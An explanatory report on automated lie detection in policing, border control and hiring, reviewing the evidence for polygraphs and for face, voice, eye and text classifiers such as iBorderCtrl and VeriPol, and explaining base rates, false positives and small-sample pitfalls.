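# Automated Lie Detection in Policing, Borders and Hiring: Evidence, Law and Lessons for Regulating AI

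## What is automated lie detection, and how does it work?

Automated lie detection uses software to judge whether a person's statement is truthful, based on measurements of the person or on their words. The software may analyze video of a face, a voice recording, eye movements, signals from the body or a written text. It usually returns a score, which an official or employer then reads. Its forerunner, the polygraph, records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. William Marston, a researcher at Harvard, began using blood pressure to look for deception as the United States entered the First World War. A few years later John Larson, a police officer with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that tracked blood pressure, pulse and breathing continuously, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

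Much of the interest in automation comes from the polygraph's slowness. An examination takes three to five hours and needs a trained examiner and sensors on the body, whereas most officers at a busy border crossing have less than 20 seconds to assess a traveller, according to the review chapter *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*. Developers also argue that software asks its questions the same way every time and is free of the suspicions that human examiners bring. The Center for Inquiry (2005), a US sceptics' organisation, recounted a test in which polygraph examiners were each told beforehand that a different employee might be the culprit. Every examiner judged the employee they had been told about deceptive and cleared the others, with complete confidence.

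### What counts as a lie

A lie is different from a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition: a person lies by making a statement to someone else, believing it to be false and intending the other person to believe it. Some philosophers dispute that the intention to deceive is necessary. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by chance the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, although what he said was true. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car, on the other hand, has said something false without lying.

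A lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which no camera or sensor records, so a detector has to measure something else and infer the lie from it. US agencies use the term "credibility assessment" for all techniques that judge truthfulness, including the polygraph. A 2007 US Department of Defense directive defined the field as using bodily reactions and behaviour "to test the agreement between an individual's memories and statements", according to FAS's *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program*. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), still the standard review of the polygraph, concluded that there is "no unique physiological response that indicates deception". A detector therefore has to infer lying from some intermediate state, such as fear or mental effort, which truthful people also experience.

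### From a question to a decision

Some systems begin with an interviewer or an on-screen avatar asking the person questions. Software that analyzes text needs only a document, such as a report someone has already filed with the police.

A device then records the response. Bag-of-Lies, a research dataset, combines smartphone video, sound, eye-tracker readings and brain signals from a headset. Software reduces such recordings to features, which are numbers describing things like the angle of the head, the pitch of the voice or the rate of blinking. *SVC 2026* (2026), a competition for deception-detection software, used Bag-of-Lies for training and gave entrants only features: facial measurements, charts of the sound energy in the voice, and estimates of emotion produced by other trained models. The emotion estimates deserve some caution, because they are guesses about a person's feelings that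 another model then uses as evidence about that person's honesty.

Next, a classifier combines the features into a score. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new cases, here as truthful or deceptive. MIT Technology Review reported after a demonstration that Silent Talker, a British system that analyses the face, tracks around 40 channels of movement and plots a probability of deception throughout an interview.

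To turn a score into a verdict, someone must set a threshold. The software reports deception for scores above it and sometimes reports "inconclusive" for a band of scores below it. The National Research Council described polygraph thresholds as policy choices, using a hypothetical test as an example. At a high threshold, the test flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people. Lowering the threshold raises those figures to 88% and 50%. The test is equally accurate at both thresholds, so choosing between them means deciding how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

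Finally, a person decides whether to let a traveller through, ask more questions or reject an applicant. That person typically sees a number, a colour or a graph, and little of what produced it.

### The five kinds of input

**Body signals.** The polygraph records respiration, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. The theory is that lying causes stress, and stress changes these measurements. Because people differ in how strongly they react, examiners compare each person's reaction to a relevant question, about the crime itself, with their reaction to a comparison question, such as whether they ever stole from someone who trusted them. A guilty person should react more strongly to the question about the crime, but an innocent person might too. The National Research Council gave the example of a weapons scientist who finds "Have you committed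 espionage?" more alarming than a question about petty theft. A different format, the concealed information test, is designed to detect whether someone recognizes details of the crime. For example, the examiner reads out five possible sums of stolen money, and only someone who knows the real sum should respond to it consistently.

**Eyes and pupils.** Eye trackers follow where a person looks, how often they blink and how wide their pupils open. The main rationale is that lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to suppress the truth, invent a replacement and keep the story straight. High mental load usually widens the pupils, slows blinking and lengthens the time the gaze rests on one spot, according to *Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking*. Gaze may also reveal what a person knows. In one simulated border check, impostors looked at the incorrect entries on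 their documents about twice as long as truth tellers did. But pupils also widen in dim light, and with interest, surprise or uncertainty, as *Truth and lies in your eyes* notes.

**Face.** Software finds the face in each video frame, tracks points on it and works out which muscles are moving. The best-known rationale comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who proposed in 1969 that a liar's fear or discomfort leaks out in involuntary movements. Ekman later popularised the microexpression, a very brief facial movement said to reveal a concealed emotion. The original hypothesis is a rather awkward fit for face-reading software, because Ekman and Friesen expected people to control their faces best and so reveal more through their hands, legs and feet. Another rationale is that a liar who tries to hide telltale signs may overdo it and look stiff, but *Unobtrusive Deception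 Detection* cautions that milder control can pass for poise.

**Voice.** Tension tightens the vocal folds, which vibrate faster and raise the pitch. Mental effort is supposed to show in hesitations, speech errors and slow replies. Researchers can measure all of this with free software, but some commercial products report their own measures, and outsiders cannot tell how these are calculated. One voice-analysis program had variables called SOS and AVJ, which its documentation linked to fear and "thinking level".

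**Text.** Wording is the only input that requires neither a sensor nor the person's presence. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) outlines the main theories of how lies differ from truthful accounts. Fabrication takes effort, which should affect how complex and detailed an account is. Genuine memories should contain more sights, sounds and context than invented ones, and liars are expected to avoid details that somebody could check. Software may count words from a dictionary of categories, count recurring word sequences, or convert passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Large language models can also classify a statement directly when prompted. However, an honest person with a poor memory or a terse writing style may also give an account with little detail.

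### Training, and the problem of knowing who lied

Each of these cues is weak on its own. *Reading lies* (2019), a review of the research, calls the nonverbal ones "faint and unreliable". Developers therefore use a computer to search for combinations of cues. In supervised training, they supply many examples, each labelled truthful or deceptive. The program predicts a label for each example, compares it with the supplied one and adjusts its internal weights to reduce its errors. Developers then test it on examples it has not seen. They need to keep all of one person's statements together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the program may do well merely by recognising speakers.

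A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may or may not be deception. Janet Rothwell, who trained the first version of Silent Talker on a few dozen clips, told MIT Technology Review that the lighting never varied, that the interviews all concerned a staged theft, and that the system broke down if a participant wore glasses. Jim O'Shea, who later took over its development, said that his team has no functioning model of how the system works and does not need one: "We let the AI figure it out." A test can be useful before anyone understands it, as the National Research Council conceded about the polygraph. But the council objected that accuracy figures without a supported theory give little reason to trust a test on people, settings or evasive tactics that nobody has yet tried, and there are many of these at borders and in job interviews.

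Supervised training also depends on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied, which is hard to get. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on text-based detection and found that only about 12% used labels that were both clear and verifiable. Another 38% relied on participants having followed instructions to lie or tell the truth. About 26% inferred the labels from something else, such as a court's decision or the impressions of human raters, who detect lies barely better than chance.

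The easiest way to get labels is to instruct people to lie. For one dataset, 80 participants each recorded four videos. In two they truthfully described someone they liked and someone they disliked, and in the other two they presented a liked person as disliked and a disliked person as liked. The experimenter knows which videos should contain lies. *Deceptively simple* lists the standard criticisms of this method: participants lie on request and with permission, have little motivation and little to lose, and hardly interact with anyone. Letting participants choose when to lie removes the instruction but yields fewer lies. Another worry is that participants do not fully comply, because they slip invented details into accounts that are supposed to be true and build false ones out of real experiences. Loconte and colleagues estimate that reported accuracy is 5.7 percentage points higher with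 these unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones, possibly because an experiment separates truth from lies more cleanly.

Confessions come from real cases with real stakes, but the test itself can influence who confesses. In an example from the National Research Council, 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph and 200 fail, so the test catches 67% of them. Police press harder on those who failed, and 30% of them confess, compared with 10% of those who passed. That makes 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A researcher who counts only the cases confirmed by confession will conclude that the test catches 86% of the guilty. Some confessions are also false, and true ones may leave things out. *A true denial or a false confession?*, which compared suspects' statements with court records, could not rule out that some suspects had confessed to "a sweetened version of the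 crime".

Facts that emerge later, such as a bank record or a phone reported stolen that turns up in its owner's drawer, are better evidence, but they take time to surface and cover only some cases. *In their own words* reports that when people were asked how they had discovered lies in real life, third parties accounted for 32% of discoveries and physical evidence for 18%, while only 14.9% of the lies came to light as they were told. A dataset built this way identifies only the lies that somebody caught and may count the rest as truths. Even solid evidence that a statement was false doesn't establish whether the speaker knew it. Recordings with serious stakes are also scarce. A courtroom collection used for training in *SVC 2025* (2025) holds 121 clips, averaging 28 seconds each.

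### The terms for right and wrong answers

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, does not show which kind of mistake a detector makes. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity, the share of liars a test flags, from specificity, the share of truthful people it clears. A false positive is a truthful person or statement flagged as deceptive. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity for people whose honesty is already known, but an officer looking at a flagged traveller does not know whether the traveller is lying. The officer needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in fact deceptive. That value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of deceptive people among all those screened. When liars are rare, even a fairly good test can flag more truthful people than liars.

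Counting false positives also requires agreement on what the test is meant to detect. At the US Department of Energy, 85 of the first 2,000 people screened by polygraph for espionage and sabotage gave suspicious responses, admitted to minor security infractions and were cleared. The examiners seemed to count these cases as successes, but officials told the National Research Council that the programme was meant to detect serious breaches, which would make all 85 false positives.

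Such mistakes matter most in policing, at borders and in hiring, because the person judged has little power to refuse the test or contest the result. A traveller needs to cross, an applicant needs the job, and someone reporting a robbery needs the police to believe them. Anyone wrongly flagged must prove that they believed what they said, usually without knowing which movement or phrase counted against them. A case involving an older technology, the polygraph, shows what can happen. In 2006 police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus, a port worker, of a knifepoint robbery, and he offered to take a polygraph test to clear his name. His mother died in the days before the test. He failed it, asked to take it again, and was refused. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

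## Can lies be detected from faces, voices, bodies or words?

People who watch and listen for lies do slightly better than chance. Software is more accurate than people in a number of experiments, especially when it analyzes words, but its accuracy drops on material unlike its training data. The evidence for detecting lies from the face alone is weaker than for any other common input.

### How well people do

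Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 research documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged short recordings of 16 strangers, about half of whom were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

Across 292 groups of people judging whether others were lying, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%. Scores varied widely only among groups that made few judgments, and groups that made thousands scored close to the overall average. In 20 direct comparisons, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers were no more accurate than ordinary people judging the same messages.

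A score of 54% reflects some real ability. Bond and DePaulo point out that, relative to how much judges differ from one another, the effect is larger than about 60% of the findings in social psychology. But the effect is too small to help someone much in deciding whether to believe a particular person.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained their judges, including the best-known study with a contrary finding. In *Truth, Lies, and Videotape*, Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) gave Canadian federal parole officers two days of training, five weeks apart. Before and after each day's training, the officers judged a set of six clips of people describing personal experiences. Their average accuracy rose from 40.4% on the first set to 76.7% on the last.

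There are several reasons to discount this improvement. Only 20 of the 32 officers came back for the second day. Each judged only six clips in the final set, so 76.7% is an average of 4.6 correct answers. The officers also started below chance, which makes the gain look bigger. A control group of students, who received neither feedback nor information about cues, reached 62.5% by the final set. Practice or easier clips may therefore explain much of the rise, leaving about 14 percentage points that the training might explain.

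Porter's later work is less encouraging about professionals' ability to detect lies. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review he co-wrote, describes a test in which police officers did no better than chance at judging the honesty of people making public pleas. It also cites a finding closer to the parole officers' job, that psychopaths, who lie prolifically and often reoffend, were more than twice as likely as other offenders to win parole after an interview.

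### Why no single cue gives a liar away

Judges may get these scores because they look for the wrong signs. People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. But teaching judges the right signs would help only if strong signs existed.

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less compelling stories and seemed tenser. Their accounts contained fewer of the small imperfections normal in honest speech. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

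Researchers express the strength of a cue as *d*, the difference between the averages for liars and truth tellers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. The median cue in the review had a *d* of about 0.10. A lack of detail, one of the better cues, had a *d* of about 0.30.

A simple formula, which Loconte and colleagues use in their meta-analysis, turns *d* into accuracy. Suppose that lies and truths are equally common, that scores for each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. Then:

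accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that falls below a given point. A *d* of 0.10 gives an accuracy of 52%, and a *d* of 0.30 gives 56%. A person who relied on one such cue would be wrong almost half the time, even if they knew exactly what to look for.

Even these estimates may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show that publication bias and small studies could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. A small study of a weak cue usually reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, and journals tend to favor publishing significant results.

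One serious reply from defenders of behavioural cues is that most laboratory lies are trivial, whereas real suspects and smugglers have a lot to lose. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues among people who were motivated to succeed. For voice pitch, *d* was 0.59 among motivated speakers and close to zero among the rest. By the same formula, a *d* of 0.59 would raise accuracy to about 62%.

However, truthful people with a lot to lose also become tense, and high stakes seem to increase suspicion more reliably than accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found that motivation made speakers look less honest whether or not they were lying. In silent video, observers judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful, compared with 47% of motivated ones. Experiments that varied motivation found lies slightly easier to detect when the stakes were higher, but comparisons across the wider literature found no such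 advantage.

The other, better reply is that a competent interviewer never relies on one cue. This is also the main argument for software. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that a good combination of cues could in theory reach about 68% accuracy.

### Does a face reveal an emotion, and does an emotion reveal a lie?

Face-reading detectors are mostly based on Ekman and Friesen's idea that a liar's emotions leak out, for example in microexpressions. A detector has to infer an emotion from a facial movement, and then a lie from the emotion. Either inference can be wrong even when the other is right. Ekman himself later warned that there is no foolproof sign of deceit and that observers can misread a person's ordinary habits.

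In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on whether emotions can be inferred from faces. They covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults from different cultures, infants and children, and people blind from birth. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but the link is too weak for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face alone.

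Angry people often don't scowl, so software that looks for scowls will miss much of their anger. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, so a scowl is poor evidence of anger even when the software measures the muscles perfectly. The second problem matters more for someone under suspicion, because the detector has to infer the cause of a movement from the movement itself.

Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study of famous actors, which found that they portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial movements and that similar poses did not reliably express the same emotion. This is a fairly generous test of the traditional view, since actors want the audience to understand them.

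Microexpression methods generally identify emotions from the same muscle patterns that Barrett and colleagues found ambiguous. A defender of these methods might object that people can partly control their posed and everyday expressions, and that only very brief movements reveal what they really feel. An expression's brevity might help to show that someone is holding it back, but it does not establish what the expression means.

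Inferring a lie from an emotion is no more reliable. Even software that measured fear without error would flag an honest traveller who was afraid of missing a flight or of being disbelieved, and would clear a liar who felt calm. Many liars may feel calm. Bond and DePaulo argue that people find their own lies easy to justify, even when the stakes are high, and so feel less torment than observers imagine.

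Direct tests of human judges support this pessimism. Judges who saw only a speaker's face rated truths and lies as almost equally honest (*d* = 0.01). Judges who saw only the body, which Ekman and Friesen expected to be more revealing, did no better, although few studies have tested this.

### The polygraph in investigations and in screening

The polygraph records bodily arousal directly, so it doesn't depend on reading a face, but examiners still have to infer deception from that arousal. The National Research Council's 2003 review concluded that this inference works much better for some kinds of question than for others.

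For tests about a specific event, the council found accuracy "well above chance, though well below perfection". That conclusion applied to people like those in the research, who had no training in how to beat the test. The council also thought the studies were generally weak, and many used staged crimes. Still, this evidence is far stronger than the evidence for reading faces.

Examiners have several advantages when they ask about a specific event. Police investigating a theft know that it took place, can write precise questions about it, and can expect the suspect to understand exactly what they mean. In security screening, examiners ask whether someone has *ever* mishandled secrets or met a foreign agent, without knowing whether there is anything to find. An honest employee may react because they wonder whether some minor lapse counts. The council found little direct research on screening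 and expected the polygraph to be less accurate there. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

Polygraph examiners give higher figures. Their professional body, the American Polygraph Association, surveyed published studies in 2011 and put accuracy at 89% for tests about a single event and 85% for tests covering several issues. Both figures leave out inconclusive results, which made up more than a tenth of the total. Using confessions as ground truth can also inflate figures from real cases, for the reasons given earlier. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the council's main findings still stood.

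### What software finds in words

Software has so far detected lies best from text. *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues) compared people and software on 62 transcripts of video-recorded interviews, 32 genuine and 30 deceptive. Lay judges got 54.7% right and experts 59.4%.

The software's accuracy depended on which features it was trained on. One set came from reality monitoring, a method of checking for the sights, sounds and context expected in genuine memories. Software trained on that set alone did not significantly outperform the human judges. Adding features related to mental effort brought accuracy to 69.4%, and features extracted automatically by language-processing software brought it to 77.3%.

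That is a clear advantage over people reading the same material. But with only 62 transcripts, sampling error alone puts a margin of about ten percentage points on either side of 77.3%, and the result is weak evidence about interviews conducted differently.

In a meta-analysis of 3,653 text-based models built on 97 datasets, Loconte and colleagues estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths are equally common. Individual cues were much less accurate, at about 55% for word-counting methods and about 60% for checking how many verifiable details an account contains.

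Methods that depend on people have reached similar accuracy. Trained coders who score statements by hand are right about 70% of the time. Interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that accuracy has a ceiling of around 70–75%, which they think current research methods are unlikely to raise.

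So far large language models have not detected lies more accurately than simpler models. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 78.7% for large language models and 79.9% for simple statistical models such as logistic regression. Smaller language models of the BERT type did best, at 83.4%. These adjusted figures are useful for comparing types of model, but they should not be compared with the 74.4% average, because they also reflect datasets in which lies and truths were not equally common.

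The result for large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the paper's examples, including GPT-4.5 and Llama 2, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing contradictions or implausible claims, so the ceiling is not necessarily permanent.

Still, more capable models will not remove every obstacle. A short statement may not contain enough information to show whether its author believed it. Developers also cannot tell whether a model has improved if they test it against wrong labels. In the meta-analysis, how researchers obtained their data and labels mattered more than which model they used. Studies using online experiments reported accuracy 18.5 percentage points higher than studies using offline ones, possibly because the online studies had more training data.

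### What software finds in faces and voices

*Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues, 2025) tested software on conversations between two people. The researchers paired 44 Swedish speakers who did not know each other. In each pair, one person completed seven sentences, such as one about a cherished memory, and the other asked follow-up questions. The first person told the truth throughout in 12 pairs and made everything up in the other 10. Each conversation lasted about 15 minutes.

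The researchers measured facial movements, gaze and features of the voice. They trained each model on 21 pairs, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this until they had tested every pair. Software scored between 36% and 55% using only the face, and between 64% and 68% using only the voice. The best system combined the outputs of one classifier for the speaker's face and another for both people's voices.

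The paper's abstract gives the best accuracy as 71%, but its detailed results give 77%, or 17 of the 22 pairs. The human conversation partners scored 59%. They believed nearly everyone, catching only one of the ten liars.

The best system caught five of the ten liars and wrongly flagged none of the 12 truthful speakers. Samuels and colleagues emphasise the absence of false accusations, which are the right kind of error to worry about. But 12 speakers are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags one truthful person in ten would still clear all 12 more than a quarter of the time.

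The researchers tried 24 combinations of inputs and methods, so the highest score is probably due in part to luck. Two of the four systems that combined separate classifiers scored 50% or less. In the truthful pairs, 79% of participants were 30 or younger, compared with 55% in the lying pairs, so some of what the software picked up may have had nothing to do with lying. Samuels and colleagues presented the study mainly as a comparison of inputs, and it is more useful for that than for estimating how well such software would work elsewhere.

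The comparison does agree with the research on people. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. Even those who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video.

Among inputs that need no sensors on the body, words have the most evidence, followed by the voice, with modest results, and then the face. Evidence for eye movements is strongest on the narrower question of whether someone recognises an object or an entry on a document. Polygraph recordings have reasonable support in investigations of a known event, but they require a cooperative subject and carefully designed questions. Combining inputs can help, although adding a weak one can make a system worse.

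### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Most developers test their models on unseen examples from the same dataset they trained on. This does not show whether the models work on another group of people answering different questions.

A tougher test is to train a model on one dataset and try it on another. Loconte and colleagues found 821 results of this kind. After adjustment, average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 81.1% for models tested within a single dataset. Only about 24% of the models in their review had been tested on independent data.

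The drop of about five points could be larger when a system moves from the laboratory to a police station. About 42% of the reports in the review used fake reviews, and 82% used English, so a "different" dataset may often be another collection of English-language reviews. That is a much smaller change than going from reviews to robbery reports.

People differ in their habits of speech and movement. Some pause when inventing an answer, while others pause before every answer. Human judges were about 56% accurate when they had already seen the speaker and about 52% accurate when they had not, which suggests that knowing someone's normal behaviour helps a little. A detector used on a traveller for the first time lacks that information. Samuels and colleagues also warn that expressions, tone and gaze differ between cultures and among neurodivergent people, so a system could make more errors about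 some groups than others.

The features that help identify lies change with the topic. A model trained on hotel reviews might learn that fake ones contain more praise and fewer remarks about the room, which is useless for judging an alibi. A cue that still works may need a different cutoff. If honest people give shorter answers at a border than in the laboratory, a model that treats short answers as suspicious will flag more of them.

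When the stakes change, both honest people and liars may behave differently. Samuels and colleagues note that models usually detect signs of heightened emotion and infer deception from them. An honest volunteer in a laboratory has little reason to be upset, but an innocent suspect in a police interview may be as frightened as a guilty one. The difference the model learned may then shrink or disappear. It could also grow if serious lies leave stronger traces, but researchers would have to show this with serious lies that they could confirm were lies.

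Liars can adapt too. Experiments show that people find prepared lies harder to detect than spontaneous ones, and someone who plans to deceive an official has time to rehearse. If a detector came into wide use, some liars would also learn what it measures.

An above-chance result in a laboratory is therefore not enough to justify field use. Developers would need to finalize the model and its cutoff before testing, then test it with the same kinds of people, questions and stakes as in field use, and with independent evidence of who lied. The same standard applies to the developers' studies of iBorderCtrl, a system for EU borders, and VeriPol, a Spanish police tool for robbery reports.

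Such a test would also need a realistic mix of lies and truths. Most experiments use roughly equal numbers of each, unlike what officials would encounter in most places where they would use a detector. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of the statements in a dataset are of one kind, the average model classifies 83.6% correctly, less than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

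## What does an accuracy figure mean for the people who are screened?

A laboratory accuracy figure does not show how likely a flagged person is to be lying. That probability, called the positive predictive value, can be very low when few of the people screened are lying, even if the test is right about three people in four.

### How much a flag proves

The formula compares the liars whom a test flags with everyone it flags:

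positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity times the base rate gives flagged liars as a share of everyone screened. The second term in the denominator gives wrongly flagged truthful people as a share of everyone screened. It multiplies the share of truthful people whom the test wrongly flags (1 − specificity) by the share of people screened who are truthful (1 − base rate).

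If 1% of 100,000 travellers at a border lie, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% flags 750 of the 1,000 liars and 24,750 of the 99,000 truthful travellers. Only about 3% of the 25,500 flagged travellers are lying. These inputs are illustrative, although 75% is close to what the developers of iBorderCtrl, the EU border system, reported from their laboratory.

The result changes enormously with the base rate:

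| Share of travellers who lie | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 750 | 24,750 | 3% |
| 5% | 3,750 | 23,750 | 14% |
| 10% | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |
| 50% | 37,500 | 12,500 | 75% |

Most laboratory studies resemble the bottom row, and border checks probably resemble one of the top rows. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) made the same calculation with iBorderCtrl's published rates and found that 13.69% of flags would be right if 5% of travellers lied, and 0.3% if one in 1,000 did.

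Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio. Here it is 75 ÷ 25, or 3, so a flag triples the odds that someone is lying, from 1:99 to 3:99. For a flag to be right more often than wrong at this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 99. A test that caught 75% of liars would then need a specificity above 99.2%.

People who pass the test may also be trusted more than the result justifies. In the border example, 99.7% of the travellers who are not flagged are truthful, but so are 99% of all travellers. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among US security officials that passing a polygraph clears someone of suspicion, and warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

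### The same calculation for robbery reports

VeriPol, the Spanish police tool for spotting false robbery reports, had much better published results. In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018), Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues tested it on 534 true reports and 588 false ones. It wrongly flagged 52 of the true reports (9.7%) and missed 43 of the false ones (7.3%).

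If 57% of robbery reports are false, then 1,000 reports include 570 false ones and 430 true ones. At those error rates, VeriPol would flag about 528 of the false reports and 42 of the true ones, so 93% of its flags would be right. If only 5% of reports are false, it would flag about 46 false reports and 93 true ones, so 33% of its flags would be right and about two out of three people it flagged would be real robbery victims.

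Nobody knows which base rate is closer to the truth. According to official statistics, police proved 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015. That figure is almost certainly too low, since some lies go undetected. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues argue that the real share could be much higher, because more than 80% of cases remained unsolved, but a report can be true even if the robbery is never solved. Their estimate of 57% comes from the police department that was most successful at exposing false reports, so it is a poor guide to the whole country.

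In a June 2017 pilot, 83.54% of the complainants whom officers questioned after the system flagged their reports confessed to making a false report. If the published error rates held and officers questioned everyone flagged, about 35% of the reports in the pilot would have been false. The true share would be lower if officers questioned only the most suspicious cases, and higher if some liars did not confess.

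VeriPol's error rates may not have held in everyday use. According to an interior ministry source cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, VeriPol flagged about one report in 20. With a false positive rate of 9.7%, it would have flagged almost one in ten even if every report had been true. Police may have used a stricter threshold, the tool may have behaved differently in police stations, or the source may have been counting only confirmed cases. The ministry has refused to release the data that could settle this, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025).

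The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. AlgorithmWatch reports that VeriPol flags 5% of true reports and misses 11% of false ones. It appears to have swapped figures from a subsample of 659 reports, in which the tool flagged 11% of true reports and missed 4% of false ones. If 5% of reports are false, the swap raises the calculated share of flags that are correct from 31% to 48%.

### Small tests that look large

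The calculations so far treat sensitivity and specificity as known, but developers estimate them from samples. If a test classified 22 out of 30 people correctly, or 73%, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracy reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 56% to 86%. With 220 correct out of 300, it would narrow to between 68% and 78%.

If all 30 people were truthful, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. At a border, that would mean wrongly flagging between about 14,000 and 44,000 of 99,000 truthful travellers.

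Researchers can make a small test look large by counting answers or video segments instead of people. In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) recorded 32 people for iBorderCtrl's lie detector, producing 448 video files and 86,586 data vectors, each summarising one second of video. Treating those vectors as independent would give an accuracy of 75% a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points, but thousands of them come from the same person in the same interview. If the software misreads one person's habitual blinking, it will probably make the same mistake in many of that person's vectors.

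Statisticians correct for this by estimating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of segments, *m* is the number per person and *ρ* (rho) is how similar results for the same person are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 13 answers from each of 32 people would be equivalent to about 59 independent observations. Cutting the interviews into 86,586 segments would raise that only to 64.

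The choice of unit also affects how developers split their data. O'Shea and colleagues measured accuracy of about 96% when segments from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, but about 75% when they tested the software on people it had not seen. They reported both figures and explained the difference. Only the lower figure is relevant to border screening, because travellers would be new to the software.

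Even the lower figure comes from only nine test runs, each with one truthful and one deceptive person. Scores for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. Treating each run as one observation gives a rough 95% interval of 57% to 94% for truthful people and 47% to 100% for deceptive ones. The team also adjusted its decision thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment, which could have inflated the results.

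VeriPol's test was far larger, and sampling error alone puts its 91.5% accuracy between about 90% and 93%. That range does not account for mistakes in the labels, or for the effect of leaving out reports that the labelling expert found uncertain, which police cannot leave out in practice.

### What a different threshold can do

The National Research Council's hypothetical test, described earlier, flags mostly truthful people at either of its two thresholds when liars are rare. Among the 100,000 travellers, the strict threshold flags 500 of the 1,000 liars and 11,880 truthful people, so 4% of flags are right. The looser threshold flags 880 liars and 49,500 truthful people, so fewer than 2% of flags are right. It flags 99 more truthful travellers for each additional liar it catches.

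Greater accuracy helps, but when very few of the people screened are guilty, most of those flagged will usually still be innocent. The National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, with a test more accurate than it expected the polygraph to be in the field. A threshold that caught 16 of the violators would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. A "friendly" threshold, set to flag few innocent employees, would let most of the violators pass.

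*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in systems that flag a person only after several suspicious matches. Requiring more matches cuts false positives quickly, but beyond a certain point the system also misses the people it is meant to find.

VeriPol's developers sensibly suggested that police use its scores to decide which cases to examine first, instead of sorting reports into true and false, because most of the true reports it wrongly flagged had scores close to 50%. They also recommended letting officers adjust the threshold according to their experience. That is harder to defend, because if officers set different thresholds, the published error rates no longer describe what happens to complainants.

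### Why an average may not apply to everyone

A false positive rate of 25% could be an average of 20% for four-fifths of travellers and 45% for the rest. People in the smaller group would be more than twice as likely to be questioned for no reason, and no one could tell this from the overall rate.

Differences of this size do occur. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its predictions of violent reoffending had a false positive rate of 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants. COMPAS does not detect lies, and it uses different data, so these figures can't be used to estimate the gap, if any, in a lie detector. But they show why developers need to measure errors separately for each group.

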